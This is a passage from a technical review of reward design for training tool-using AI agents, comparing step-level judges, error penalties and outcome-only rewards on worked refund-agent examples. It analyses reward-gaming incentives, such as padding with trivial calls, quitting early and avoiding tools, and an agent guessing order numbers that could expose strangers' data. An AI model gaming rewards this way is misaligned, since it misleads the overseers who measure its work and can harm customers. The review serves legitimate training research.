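| 4. Stuck | −1, −1, −1 | 0, −1, −1 |
| 5. Repaired, then failed | −1, +1, −1 | 0, +1, −1 |

The guessing trace keeps its three −1s in both columns because the agent had the customer's number and made up others.

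The labels work well for the stuck trace, and they reward the repair in trace 5 while still penalising the wrong refund. But the lucky fourth lookup in the guessing trace gets the same +1 as the informed repair in trace 2. The labels also don't reflect how much damage a step does. In the first column, the labels for trace 5 add up to −1 and those for the stuck trace to −3, although trace 5 did far more harm.

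The researchers built the benchmark by having five models attempt each of 200 tasks from four existing tests. Two experts independently labelled all 8,509 steps in the resulting 1,000 traces. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both experts could see labels suggested by three language models, and this may have made them agree more often. When another group labelled 100 of the traces without suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, so the suggestions probably had only a modest effect.

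Even traces that ended in success contained wrong steps.

| Source of tasks | Wrong steps in successful traces | Correct steps in failed traces |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 8.0% | 47.3% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 3.8% | 64.3% |

An outcome-only reward misjudges both kinds of step. Correct steps in failed traces look like the larger problem, at least for BFCL, where they made up nearly two thirds of the total.

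The share of correct steps is a poor way to compare agents, though. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the smallest of the five models, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. *AgentProcessBench* attributes this to the model's tendency to quit early on difficult tasks. Suppose one agent looks up an order correctly and then wrongly tells the customer that it can't issue refunds, so half of its steps are correct. Another agent makes the same lookup, misreads the price and takes nine more steps that rely on the wrong figure. The rule about dependent steps gives all nine a −1, so only a tenth of its steps are correct. Both agents fail to give the right refund, but the first scores five times higher. Training on this share would reward agents for quitting as soon as a task became difficult.

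### How well models apply the labels

*AgentProcessBench* then asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of traces, it correctly identified the first wrong step or found that there was none. The best open model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same two measures.

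Those step scores are less impressive when compared with a judge that answers +1 every time. A rough calculation from the benchmark's statistics suggests that about 63% of all steps are correct, so that judge would score about 63%. Most of the open models scored lower.

Only about 5% of steps are neutral by the same calculation, so a judge could get nearly all of them wrong and still score well. Neutral steps were the hardest for both the best proprietary model and the best open one. The paper describes this as difficulty separating neutral steps from errors, but the judges often made the opposite mistake and labelled neutral steps +1. One reason is that the value of an exploratory step may become clear only later, when the agent uses what it found or doesn't, and a judge that follows the rule against hindsight can't take those later steps into account.

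This weakness matters for failed tool calls because 0 is the right label for an outage or a fair probe, and a label of +1 rewards the agent for a call that achieved little. The judges also sometimes failed to notice that an agent was repeating a failed action unchanged. A simple program can detect exact repeats without a model by comparing the arguments of consecutive calls, and it can check whether the error was one that a retry could fix.

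The rule that spreads −1 to dependent steps also needs a capable judge. The researchers used step labels to help choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode as judge, the chosen attempt was right 64.2% of the time under the rule and 50.9% when the judge assessed each step independently. With the reasoning mode off, the rule gave 49.1% and independent assessment gave 52.8%. It is plausible that the rule hurts a weaker judge, because wrongly flagging one step also mislabels the later steps that depend on it. But all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had only 53 questions. The larger gap would then be seven questions.

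Judges do much worse on longer traces. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in failed attempts that averaged around 30 steps. The best result was 26.8% for programming and 32.3% for computer use. These figures are not directly comparable with the 65.8% in *AgentProcessBench*, which also gives credit for recognising traces without errors and defines a mistake differently. Rahman and colleagues don't count an action that only reads information as a mistake, so in trace 5 the first mistake would be the 400-dollar refund, whereas *AgentProcessBench* could mark the lookup before it.

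Training can improve judges considerably. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled traces, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger general models. In *AgentProcessBench*, training a judge on 800 of the traces raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Neither result shows how well the trained judge recognises repairs, as opposed to mistakes.

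### Judging a call from what came before

Another way to judge a call is to compare it with an alternative. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools and two possible next actions, and asks which is correct. In one example, the tool for copying files works only within the current directory, so the judge should prefer changing to the right directory first over a copy command with a longer file path. The judge sees nothing that happens after the choice, so a lucky result can't influence it.

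The benchmark contains just under 1,000 of these pairs. For some, Li and colleagues took a correct trace, stopped it at one step and had a model propose a different action. For the rest, they let a model attempt the whole task, kept only the failures, and had another model find the first wrong step and suggest a correction. Three models checked the pairs, and humans reviewed some of the cases where the models disagreed.

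A judge that picks at random would be right about half the time. GPT-5 scored 74.4% on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.1%. A small judge that Li and colleagues trained for this task reached 78.6%, but its training data included tasks from two of the four sources. On one of those, BFCL, it scored 86.4%, while GPT-5 scored 44.1%. A score below chance is odd for a strong model, so success on the BFCL pairs may depend on familiarity with how the benchmark defines a correct action.

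In principle, such a judge can credit a repair. Given the failed lookup of 1043 and the message about the format, it could compare looking up A-1043 with sending 1043 again, and should choose A-1043. But *ToolPRMBench* doesn't test this. Its conversations either follow a correct trace or stop just before the agent's first mistake, so the agent never has its own mistake to repair. A high score is therefore no evidence that a judge can recognise a good repair. *ParaRecover* (2026) has a more suitable design, although it tests agents instead of judges. It gives agents traces that already contain errors, some from the previous round and others that have spread over several rounds, and tests whether they can find and correct those errors.

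Even with suitable examples, a judge that sees only the earlier conversation can assess just the first two parts of a recovery, which are whether the agent has reacted to the error and whether the proposed change makes sense. It can't tell whether the new call will work or whether a repeated refund will pay the customer twice, although it can favour a response that checks the order first. A scorer would need the rest of the trace, and often the shop's records, to settle those points.

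Probes cause a different problem when a judge compares two actions. Suppose the order format is undocumented and the agent looks up 1043 to see whether the tool accepts it. If the correct trace goes straight to A-1043, the lookup of 1043 becomes the wrong answer in the pair, and the judge has no neutral option. If the alternative were a made-up number such as D-1043, the same lookup could be the right answer. A call that is worse than the best available action is not necessarily a mistake. Similarly, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* counts a tentative hypothesis as an error only once the player accepts it. The judge can rank a probe below a better call, but a scorer that turns every lost comparison into a −1 would penalise the agent for probing.

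## Penalising every failed call

Judges that label each step often misread what the agent was doing. An error penalty avoids this problem because the software that runs the tools already records which calls failed. The scorer only has to decide how much to subtract and when.

### Forms of the penalty

The simplest penalty is a flat deduction. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained models to solve competition mathematics problems by writing and running Python. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. An optional penalty subtracts 0.5 if any code in the response fails to run, no matter how many pieces fail.

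A scorer can also reward the share of calls that work, as Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-R1*, did for an agent that answers research questions by writing code. Their reward is

answer score + 0.3 × (blocks parsed / blocks written) + 0.3 × (blocks run / blocks parsed)

where a block is one piece of code and the answer score is 1, 0.5 or 0. One failure costs less in a long attempt than in a short one, so an agent could dilute its errors with harmless calls that are sure to work.

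In other systems, the agent loses a bonus when a call fails. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images using tools that read text, find objects and count things. On questions where tools clearly help, the agent earns up to 0.5 extra for a correct answer with at least one tool call and no execution errors. It loses the bonus after a single failed call, even if it fixes the call.

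The harshest form is an error budget, which ends the attempt after a fixed number of failed calls. If the agent hasn't finished the task by then, the attempt counts as a failure.

The table below applies these rules to the five refund traces. A failed lookup counts as code that doesn't run. The ToolVision score uses a bonus of 0.5 and omits the method's smaller terms for format and excessive calls. The error budget ends an attempt at the third failed call.

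| Trace | ToRL | Tool-R1 | ToolVision | Error budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2. Repaired | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Guessing | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Stuck | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Repaired, then failed | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

ToRL's and ToolVision's rules each give one repaired slip the same score as three invented order numbers. Tool-R1's rule scores them only 0.08 apart. It also scores trace 5 above the stuck trace, because the 400-dollar refund counts as code that ran. The error budget stops the guessing agent before it reaches A-1043, but it would also stop an agent that met three dropped connections.

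Under GRPO, the effect of a deduction also depends on the rest of the group. With ToRL's scores, the five traces have a mean of −0.2 and advantages of about +1.11, +0.65, +0.65, −1.21 and −1.21. The repaired and guessing traces still have positive advantages, so training makes their failed lookups more probable despite the penalty. If the group contained only the three successful traces, the advantages would be about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and training would make everything in the repaired trace less probable, including the repair.

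Over many groups, a flat deduction shouldn't discourage repair itself. Fixing a failed call doesn't recover the 0.5, but it may still turn a −1 into a 1. The deduction mainly affects whether the agent makes a risky call at all. A penalty for each failed call can also discourage repair, because every retry puts more of the reward at risk.

### When a call is worth the risk

Suppose an agent can answer a problem directly or run some code first. Let p₀ be its chance of a correct answer without code, p₁ its chance with code, and q the probability that the code fails. Under ToRL's rule, the expected rewards are

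without code: 2p₀ − 1

with code: 2p₁ − 1 − 0.5q

Running the code pays only if 2(p₁ − p₀) is greater than 0.5q, which means

p₁ − p₀ > q/4

If the code fails 60% of the time, it has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. If it fails 10% of the time, 2.5 points are enough.

For example, an agent might solve 30% of problems without code and 40% with it. Without a penalty, its expected reward is −0.4 if it answers directly and −0.2 if it runs code, so training favours running code. If 60% of calls fail, the penalty lowers the expected reward for running code to −0.5. The agent then gets more reward by never running code, even though code would let it solve a third more problems.

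The trigger for the penalty matters as much as its size. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) penalises an attempt only if every piece of code in it fails, so a repaired error carries no penalty. Suppose an agent tries up to three times, stops when its code works, and has a 60% chance of failing on each try. The gain that code must bring is then as follows, with each penalty given as a share of the reward difference between a right and a wrong answer.

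| Penalty | When it applies | Code must add more than |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter (ToRL) | Once, if any try fails | 15 points |
| One quarter | For each failed try | 29 points |
| One tenth | Once, if all tries fail | 2 points |
| One half | Once, if all tries fail | 11 points |

These figures assume the tries are independent. An agent that learns from the error message should fail less often on its second try, which helps its score most under the rules that excuse repaired errors.

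Taking away a bonus after a failed call changes the incentives again. In ToolVision, an answer without tools earns no bonus either, so an agent whose call fails loses nothing it could have kept by avoiding tools. But once the agent has made one clean call, it has a bonus to lose. Suppose it now has a 60% chance of being right and is considering another call with a 60% chance of failing. Answering immediately is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If it makes the call, a correct answer is worth 1.2 on average, so its chance of being right must rise to 75% to match that 0.9, assuming a failed call doesn't itself make the answer worse. In the refund shop, the agent might skip the call that checks the price.

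### The argument about exploration

The usual objection to error penalties is that they stop an agent from exploring its tools. It rests on four claims:

1. Early in training, many of the agent's calls fail.
2. Even when they work, they add little to its chance of success.
3. The agent can avoid the risk by answering directly or by writing code too simple to fail.
4. Once it does this, it gets no practice, so its calls never become good enough to justify the risk.

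There is good evidence that calls fail often early in training. Dupty, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do chores in a simulated house. After 25 training steps without an error penalty, about 46% of its actions had no effect, and after 100 steps the share was still 31%.

Early tool calls can also help little or even do harm. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, tested general-purpose models on five mathematics benchmarks before training them to use tools. Prompting the models to use tools lowered average accuracy from 41.8% to 37.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 52.6% to 45.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. After training with ordinary GRPO, the same models reached 51.7% and 60.2% with tools. An agent that had given up on tools at the start would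 have had no chance to learn to use them well.

The gain is larger for models that specialise in mathematics. Li, Zou and Liu report that access to Python raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct from 35.9% to 41.3% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 39.8% to 47.4% at 7 billion. Under their penalty, a gain of 5.4 points outweighs the penalty only if code fails in fewer than about 22% of responses, and a gain of 7.6 points only if it fails in fewer than about 30%. So even a model that is more accurate with the tool can score higher without it while its code is unreliable.

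Agents sometimes stop using tools even when errors aren't penalised. When Mao, Sun and colleagues rewarded only the outcome, tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. They explain that every call risks bad code, a failed execution or a misread result, so answering directly can be safer. An error penalty would have given the agent another reason to avoid tools.

ToRL reports the opposite result. With a reward for correct answers alone, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and a growing proportion of the code ran without errors. Python was probably more useful to these models from the start because they were built for mathematics. Whether an agent gives up a tool seems to depend on how much the tool helps it, as the break-even calculation suggests.

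The claim that avoidance becomes permanent has the least support. In a review of earlier work, Chen and colleagues argue that strong early penalties on the number of calls push agents towards avoiding tools instead of learning when they help. They don't test this argument, and it isn't about penalties on failed calls. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would penalise errors until the agent stopped calling its tools, then remove the penalty and see whether it started again.

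An error budget limits practice more directly, since the agent can't learn what would have worked if the attempt ends early. If 60% of calls fail and the third failure ends the attempt, an agent that needs two working calls has a 52% chance of getting them. Chen and colleagues similarly criticise limits on the total number of calls. They argue that small limits cut off valid attempts at hard problems, and that the sudden end makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit.

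A budget also has to suit the length of the task. Suppose all failures come from the servers. If an attempt needs nine calls and each has a 5% chance of failing, fewer than 1% of attempts reach three failures in those nine calls. At a 25% failure rate, about 40% do. A budget that seems generous for a refund could therefore end many long attempts for reasons outside the agent's control.

### Experiments with failing code

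Li, Zou and Liu tried penalising failed calls because successful execution was correlated with correct answers in their data. This correlation doesn't show that preventing errors would produce more correct answers, because a hard problem can cause both broken code and a wrong answer. Adding the penalty when they trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve accuracy. They suspect that the model wrote overly simple code to avoid errors, but they don't report measuring the code's simplicity. Their default training omits the penalty and rewards only the answer.

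This result is weak evidence about repaired errors, however, because ToRL by default lets the model run code only once per response. It ignores any further requests, so a model whose code fails has to continue in words. In a separate test, allowing a second run raised average accuracy by about 2%. Some of that gain may have come from repairs, but a second run can also check a result or do another calculation. Li, Zou and Liu show one response in which the model reads a type error, fixes its code and finds the right answer. The penalty would have lowered that response's score from 1 to 0.5.

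Li, Tang and colleagues got better results from a penalty that doesn't apply to repaired errors. They also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics, but let them run code several times per response. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in either case they subtracted ω if all the code in the response failed. The penalty was meant to stop models from failing over and over.

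The test used two models and AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Before reinforcement learning, one model was trained on Prompt-Hint examples, which included a general suggestion to use Python, and the other on Hint-Engineering examples, which included hints at specific points, such as the start of a long manual calculation.

| Earlier training | No penalty | ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Hint | 37.9% | 43.1% |
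| Hint-Engineering | 38.3% | 41.0% |

Accuracy got worse with a stronger penalty, such as ω = 0.5. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that a large penalty discourages the model from experimenting with code, which is what the exploration argument predicts.

The gains are less certain than they look. They are calculated from the highest accuracy each model reached during training, which tends to favour lucky fluctuations, and the larger gain is equivalent to about one and a half problems. But both models improved, which at least shows that a small penalty doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

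The way GRPO scales rewards might explain part of the benefit. Suppose a model gets a hard problem wrong in all eight attempts, and only one attempt has no working code. The model would learn nothing from an outcome-only reward. With ω = 0.1, the attempt with no working code gets the same large negative advantage as the attempt with the dropped connection in the earlier example. The model can then learn to write working code even from problems it can't yet solve.

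As in that example, the size of the deduction makes no difference here, so a larger ω can only do harm in groups with more varied results. When some attempts succeed and others fail, a large penalty makes an attempt with broken code look much worse than an ordinary wrong answer, so training discourages the use of code more strongly. Li, Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also report a gain from adding both of their code rewards, one for parsing and one for running. Accuracy on GAIA, the benchmark of research questions, rose from 16.36% to 18.79%. The percentages fit a test of 165 questions, which would make the gain four questions. Because both rewards were added at the same time, the experiment can't show whether discouraging runtime errors helped. Mao, Sun and colleagues show that it matters which questions earn a tool bonus, but they don't compare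 a bonus that is lost after a single error with one that is kept if the agent fixes the error.

### A penalty that increased exploration

Dupty and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the claim that penalties suppress exploration. Their main experiments use ALFWorld, a simulator that describes a house in text. The agent has to do chores such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, and it often gets stuck repeating an action that can't work.

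The penalty applies whenever the agent receives an observation that has already appeared in the same attempt. Each repetition subtracts 1/40 of the reward for finishing the task. ALFWorld returns the same observation, "Nothing happens.", for every impossible action. The agent therefore isn't penalised for failing once and then correcting the action, but every later failure in the attempt is penalised, even if it comes from a different action. The penalty can also fall on actions that work, such as returning to a countertop that looks the same as before.

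To isolate the effect of the penalty, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents with identical settings apart from the penalty. They then tested both on the same 128 attempts after 100 training steps. These are the results in scenes of the kind used for training:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
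| Different locations visited per attempt | 4.68 | 6.17 |
| Failed actions after the first, per attempt | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Failed actions followed by a possible one | 47.2% | 59.9% |

The results in unfamiliar scenes were similar. During training, the agent with the penalty also saw about 116,000 distinct combinations of game and observation, compared with 85,000 for the other agent. It began to explore more widely before most of its advantage in completed tasks appeared, which was after the first 50 training steps. This timing fits the explanation that exploration led to success, although each agent was trained only once.

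The last row of the table shows what Dupty and colleagues call recovery, which only requires that the agent's next action after a failed call be possible. This is a weaker standard than repairing the call. An agent that fails to open the fridge and then walks to the sink counts as having recovered, whether or not it needed the fridge. The figures show that the penalty helped the agent break out of runs of failures, but not that the agent learned to fix what went wrong.

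The effect on recovery was also less clear after longer training. Dupty and colleagues compared their agent with one they trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. In unfamiliar scenes, their agent had fewer failed actions after the first (0.23 per attempt, compared with 0.38). But it followed only 64.6% of its failures with a possible action, compared with 78.1% for the GiGPO agent. In familiar scenes, their agent did so more often than the GiGPO agent (92.5%, compared with 88.9%). Neither gap is strong evidence about the penalty's effect, because the unfamiliar scenes produced only about 50 failures for one agent and 73 for the other, and the two training methods differ in more than the penalty.

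In ALFWorld, the agent also can't stop using tools, which is the easiest way to avoid an error penalty. It has to act at every step until it finishes the task or runs out of steps, so it can avoid the penalty only by doing something that produces a new observation. Penalising repetition therefore pushes the agent to explore, whereas penalising code errors can lead a model to use its tool less.

The agent also has less excuse for failing, because the prompt lists every possible action at each step. Trying an impossible action is therefore careless in the sense used earlier. The experiment can't show what happens when an agent has to probe a poorly documented tool.

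In the refund shop, the same rule would rightly penalise the stuck agent for its second and third errors. But whether it penalised the guessing agent would depend on how the shop words its error messages. If every failed lookup returned "order not found", the rule would penalise the agent's second and third guesses, but if the message included the order number, each error would look new and the rule would penalise none of the three.

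The rule could also penalise a sensible check. If a refund times out and the agent looks up the order again, but the refund didn't go through, the lookup returns the same text as before and the agent loses 1/40.

### Size, timing and target

The experiments don't establish one correct penalty size, partly because small deductions can add up to a large one. Dupty and colleagues deducted 1/40 for each repeated observation. Early in training, their agent took about 47 steps per attempt and repeated an observation on 63% of them, so it lost about 30 deductions, or three quarters of the reward for success. A penalty of 1/10 would have taken away about three times the success reward at the same rate of repetition, and in their tests it made training unstable. With a penalty of 1/100, the agent did no better than with none. A developer who penalises each error should therefore check the total that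 a typical early attempt would lose.

GRPO makes the size of the penalty harder to control. It rescales rewards within a group of attempts at one task, which can give a small penalty the same effect as a large one. Dupty and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards this way, so a penalty of 1/40 may not be a good value for GRPO.

One way to deal with timing is to make the penalty depend on how well the agent is doing. Chen and colleagues multiply the reward for each attempt by

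d + (1 − d) × exp(−β(c − c_min))

where d is the share of attempts in the group that failed, c is the number of tool calls in this attempt and c_min is the smallest number in any correct attempt. β sets the strength of the penalty, and their main experiments use β = 1. When most attempts fail, d is close to 1 and extra calls cost little. In a group of 16 attempts, one extra call lowers the reward for a correct answer by about 8% if two attempts succeed and by about 59% if 15 do. To find out whether a question needs tools at all, they also make at least two of the 16 attempts without any.

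Different values of β gave similar results for roughly the first 25 training steps, as expected from this design. Later, a moderate penalty improved accuracy and a very large one could reduce it. With the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the penalty raised the average number of calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the answer score from 54.1 to 51.2. On the MATH benchmark, removing it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 87.6% and barely changed the number of calls. A penalty can therefore reduce calls without lowering accuracy. But Chen and colleagues don't compare their rule with a penalty of constant strength, so it is unclear how much the timing contributes.

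Their rule also counts every extra call, whether it fails or not. The next table compares it with the two penalties that don't apply to a single repaired error. In the table, a correct refund earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0, and each failed lookup of an unknown order returns the same message.

| Trace | All calls fail: −0.1 | Repeated observation: −1/40 | Extra calls, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
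| 1. Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Repaired | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3. Guessing | 1 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 4. Stuck | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 5. Repaired, then failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on extra calls separates the clean, repaired and guessing traces, but it would also reduce the reward for an agent that made an extra lookup to check the price. The other two penalties don't affect the repaired trace and single out the stuck one, but they put the stuck trace below trace 5, where the agent gave away 360 dollars. Only the penalty on repeated observations distinguishes the repaired trace from the guessing one without lowering the score for the repair, and the difference is just 0.05.

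These experiments give little reason to penalise a failed call that the agent fixes straight away. ToRL's flat penalty brought no improvement, and the clearest gains came from penalties that exempt such calls. Tool-R1's reward does penalise them, but its gain was small and may have come from better-formed code. Penalising repeats of the same failed call makes more sense, provided that the scorer exempts sensible retries after an outage. A developer who still prefers clean traces to repaired ones can leave the reward unchanged and select the cleaner successes for training.

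## Rewarding only the final result

A scorer that uses only the final result gives the clean, repaired and guessing traces the same reward, however many calls failed. Many recent systems for training mathematics models work this way, often by design.

### The case for ignoring errors

The simplest argument for this approach is that the customer wants the result. If she gets her 40 dollars back, she has little reason to care that the agent first looked up 1043. A scorer that deducts points for the slip measures something she didn't ask for.

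A good result is also harder to fake than a clean record. An agent can reduce its error count by avoiding difficult calls or adding easy ones, but neither puts 40 dollars on the right card. This argument is only as strong as the check on the result. Shang and colleagues trained only on problems whose answers are whole numbers, because automatic checkers can fail to match equivalent expressions, such as (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) and (a+c)(c+b)(b+a), and would then mark a correct answer wrong.

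Ignoring errors also lets the agent experiment, for example by probing an undocumented tool, with no penalty beyond the extra call. The scorer never has to work out whether the agent or the server caused a failure.

Finally, the alternatives need information that developers rarely have. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tried rewarding individual steps in FrozenLake, a puzzle where the agent walks across a grid to a goal. A program can calculate the exact value of every move, and rewards based on those values helped, especially when the agent had few moves available. No such calculation exists for BFCL, the benchmark of function calls. GiGPO and PPO, two training methods that give more detailed credit, did about as well on BFCL as plain GRPO when turns were scarce. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to score each step didn't reliably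 solve the problem either.

### Why the errors stop falling

The main objection to this reward is that training reinforces the failed calls in successful traces. Shang and colleagues measured the share of tool calls that failed in traces that reached the correct answer. Under plain GRPO, this share fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. The traces also tended to be long, which increased the compute needed for training.

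The charge needs some refinement, though. If reinforcing failed calls made them more attractive than working ones, the share should have risen. Suppose a fraction e of the attempts at a task contain a failed call. Let s₁ be the success rate of those attempts and s₀ the success rate of the others. The average reward is then e·s₁ + (1 − e)·s₀, and attempts with a failed call differ from that average by

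(1 − e)(s₁ − s₀)

Suppose 40% of attempts contain a failed call. If those attempts succeed 50% of the time and the others succeed 80% of the time, the attempts with a failed call have a success rate 0.18 below the overall average, so training discourages the failed calls. If the agent gets better at repair and attempts with a failed call succeed 78% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.012. The pressure to avoid errors is then one-fifteenth as strong, before GRPO rescales the rewards.

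So the better an agent becomes at fixing its mistakes, the less an outcome-only reward discourages it from making them. This would produce the pattern that Shang and colleagues observed, although they didn't measure the two success rates. The agent may have stopped improving its calls because further improvement would hardly have changed its answers, so the plateau isn't necessarily a sign of failed training.

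Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error can do. A failed run of Python wastes some computing time. Looking up B-1043 may expose a stranger's order, and rewarding the agent only for the customer's successful refund does not discourage that lookup.

### Selecting the cleaner successes

The remedy in rStar2-Agent leaves the reward alone and changes which traces the model learns from. Shang and colleagues call it resampling on correct, and it works as follows for each problem:

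1. The model makes twice as many attempts as training needs. In their runs, it makes 32 and training uses 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 for its answer.
3. The program keeps half of the failures, chosen at random.
4. It also keeps half of the successes, but prefers those with few errors.
5. GRPO calculates advantages from the rewards of the selected attempts, using the same formula as before.

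To rank the successes, the program gives each one an error ratio:

p_err = failed calls / all calls, or 0.5 if the trace contains no calls

It then adds a score for formatting problems. This score is 1 if the response has no marked answer. Otherwise, the score is the number of extra answers divided by the number of turns, capped at 1. The chance that the program selects a success is inversely proportional to the sum of the two scores.

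The three successful refund traces have error ratios of 0, 0.33 and 0.6. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, two of each kind in the table below, all with perfect formatting. The program keeps three of the six successes and two of the four failures. It can't divide by the clean traces' score of 0, so assume it always keeps clean traces when there is room for them.

| Trace | Failed calls / all calls | Error ratio | Chance of selection |
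|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | 0 / 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2. Repaired | 1 / 3 | 0.33 | 32% |
| 3. Guessing | 3 / 5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| 4. Stuck | 3 / 3 | Not used | 50% |
| 5. Repaired, then failed | 1 / 3 | Not used | 50% |

The selected group has three successes and two failures, so each success gets an advantage of 0.82, as in the original group of five. But the program often leaves out the less tidy successes, so over many selections a clean trace contributes an average of 0.82, a repaired one 0.26 and a guessing one 0.15.

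This average can't fall below zero for a successful trace, so at worst a repair in one gets no credit. By contrast, in a group of only the clean, repaired and guessing traces, ToRL's flat penalty gave the repaired trace an advantage of −0.71, so training would have discouraged the repair. With selection, all the rewards in that group would be equal and the model would learn nothing from it. Repairs in failed traces are still discouraged along with the rest of the trace, as they are under any outcome-only reward.

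However, selection can't improve an agent's tool calls on tasks it always completes. This matters because by the end of the second of three training stages, Shang and colleagues' model was solving more than 70% of the problems in a batch on every attempt. They then moved on to harder problems.

### Weaknesses of the error ratio

The default of 0.5 is meant to encourage tool use, since it makes a correct answer without tools less likely to be selected than one where most calls worked. But if more than half of the calls in a trace failed, the answer without tools is favoured. The guessing trace, at 0.6, would lose to a correct answer reached without looking anything up. Early in training, when many calls fail, the default could therefore discourage tool use, although the model in this case had already practised calling tools on ordinary examples.

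As with Tool-R1's reward, an agent can also improve its score by adding trivial calls that are sure to work. If the guessing agent looked up A-1043 five more times, it would have three errors in ten calls. Its ratio would be 0.3, which is lower, and so better, than the repaired trace's 0.33, even though it made the same three bad guesses and the extra calls were useless. Padding doesn't raise the attempt's reward, but it makes the attempt more likely to survive selection, so training could gradually make padding more common. Shang and colleagues don't report seeing this. Counting failed calls instead of using a ratio would remove the benefit of padding, but it would penalize long tasks more.

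Like any raw error count, the ratio also treats three dropped connections the same as three invented order numbers. This matters less in the paper's experiments, where the only tool runs Python and most failures are probably caused by the model.

### What the selection achieved

Shang and colleagues compared their method with plain GRPO over 300 training steps, keeping the other settings the same. The version with selection was more accurate on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions throughout, and its responses were substantially shorter. The share of failed calls in correct traces also kept falling instead of levelling off. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 72.1% of the 2024 problems and 64.2% of the 2025 problems after 300 steps, and 80.6% and 69.8% after 510 steps.

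These results are good evidence that the selection works as a whole, but weaker evidence that removing errors improved the reasoning. The program also selects for formatting, and a correct trace may have few errors because the model understood the problem better. The error ratio would then help by picking out good reasoning, even if the errors themselves did no harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one run that selected on formatting alone and another that selected on some other sign of good reasoning, such as length. The method also has to generate twice as many attempts, although shorter responses offset some of the extra computation.

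The comparison doesn't include a run with an error penalty, so it can't show that selection is better than penalising. The case against penalties is based mainly on reasoning rather than experiments. Besides the worry about exploration, Shang and colleagues object that penalties and step rewards need careful tuning, sometimes need a separately trained reward model, and give the agent something to exploit.

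They report one experiment that supports their caution. They made correct traces less likely to be selected if they contained repeated phrases, and both accuracy and response length got worse. When they examined the rejected traces, they found that the filter couldn't reliably distinguish pointless repetition from careful work. A model that runs similar code twice with different inputs may be checking its answer. The same mistake is possible with failed calls, because a reasonable probe and a careless slip produce the same error message. Preferring some successful traces over others can therefore discourage good habits if the measure used is crude.

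### Whether failed calls do any harm

All of this assumes that a successful trace is better without errors, which Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) question in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. During training, they raised the limit on code runs per response from two to four. They then collected 16 responses to each of 60 AIME problems.

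| | Correct responses (345) | Wrong responses (615) |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of code per response | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| All code ran | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| At least one piece failed | 39.4% | 64.0% |
| Last piece of code ran | 65.5% | 40.2% |

Bai and colleagues found that 39.4% of correct responses contain code that failed, and they suggest that error messages can help by forcing the model to reconsider. In 36.0% of wrong responses, all the code ran, so they argue that working code with flawed logic can do more damage than code that fails, because the model accepts a plausible result and stops checking.

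The second conclusion makes sense, although the figure can't establish it. A response can contain only working, correct code and still go wrong in the reasoning around it. The first conclusion is weaker. The last piece of code failed in 34.5% of correct responses, while only about 5% contain a failure and then end with working code. If error messages helped mainly by prompting repairs, the second group should be larger than the first. So in most correct responses with failed code, the model found the answer in words or from an earlier piece of code.

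About 49% of the responses in which all the code ran were correct, compared with about 26% of those with a failure. Among the responses with a failure, the model was right about 40% of the time if its last piece of code ran and 24% of the time if it didn't. This difference is consistent with repair helping, but only about 43 responses were repaired, and the model may have found it easier to repair code on easier problems.

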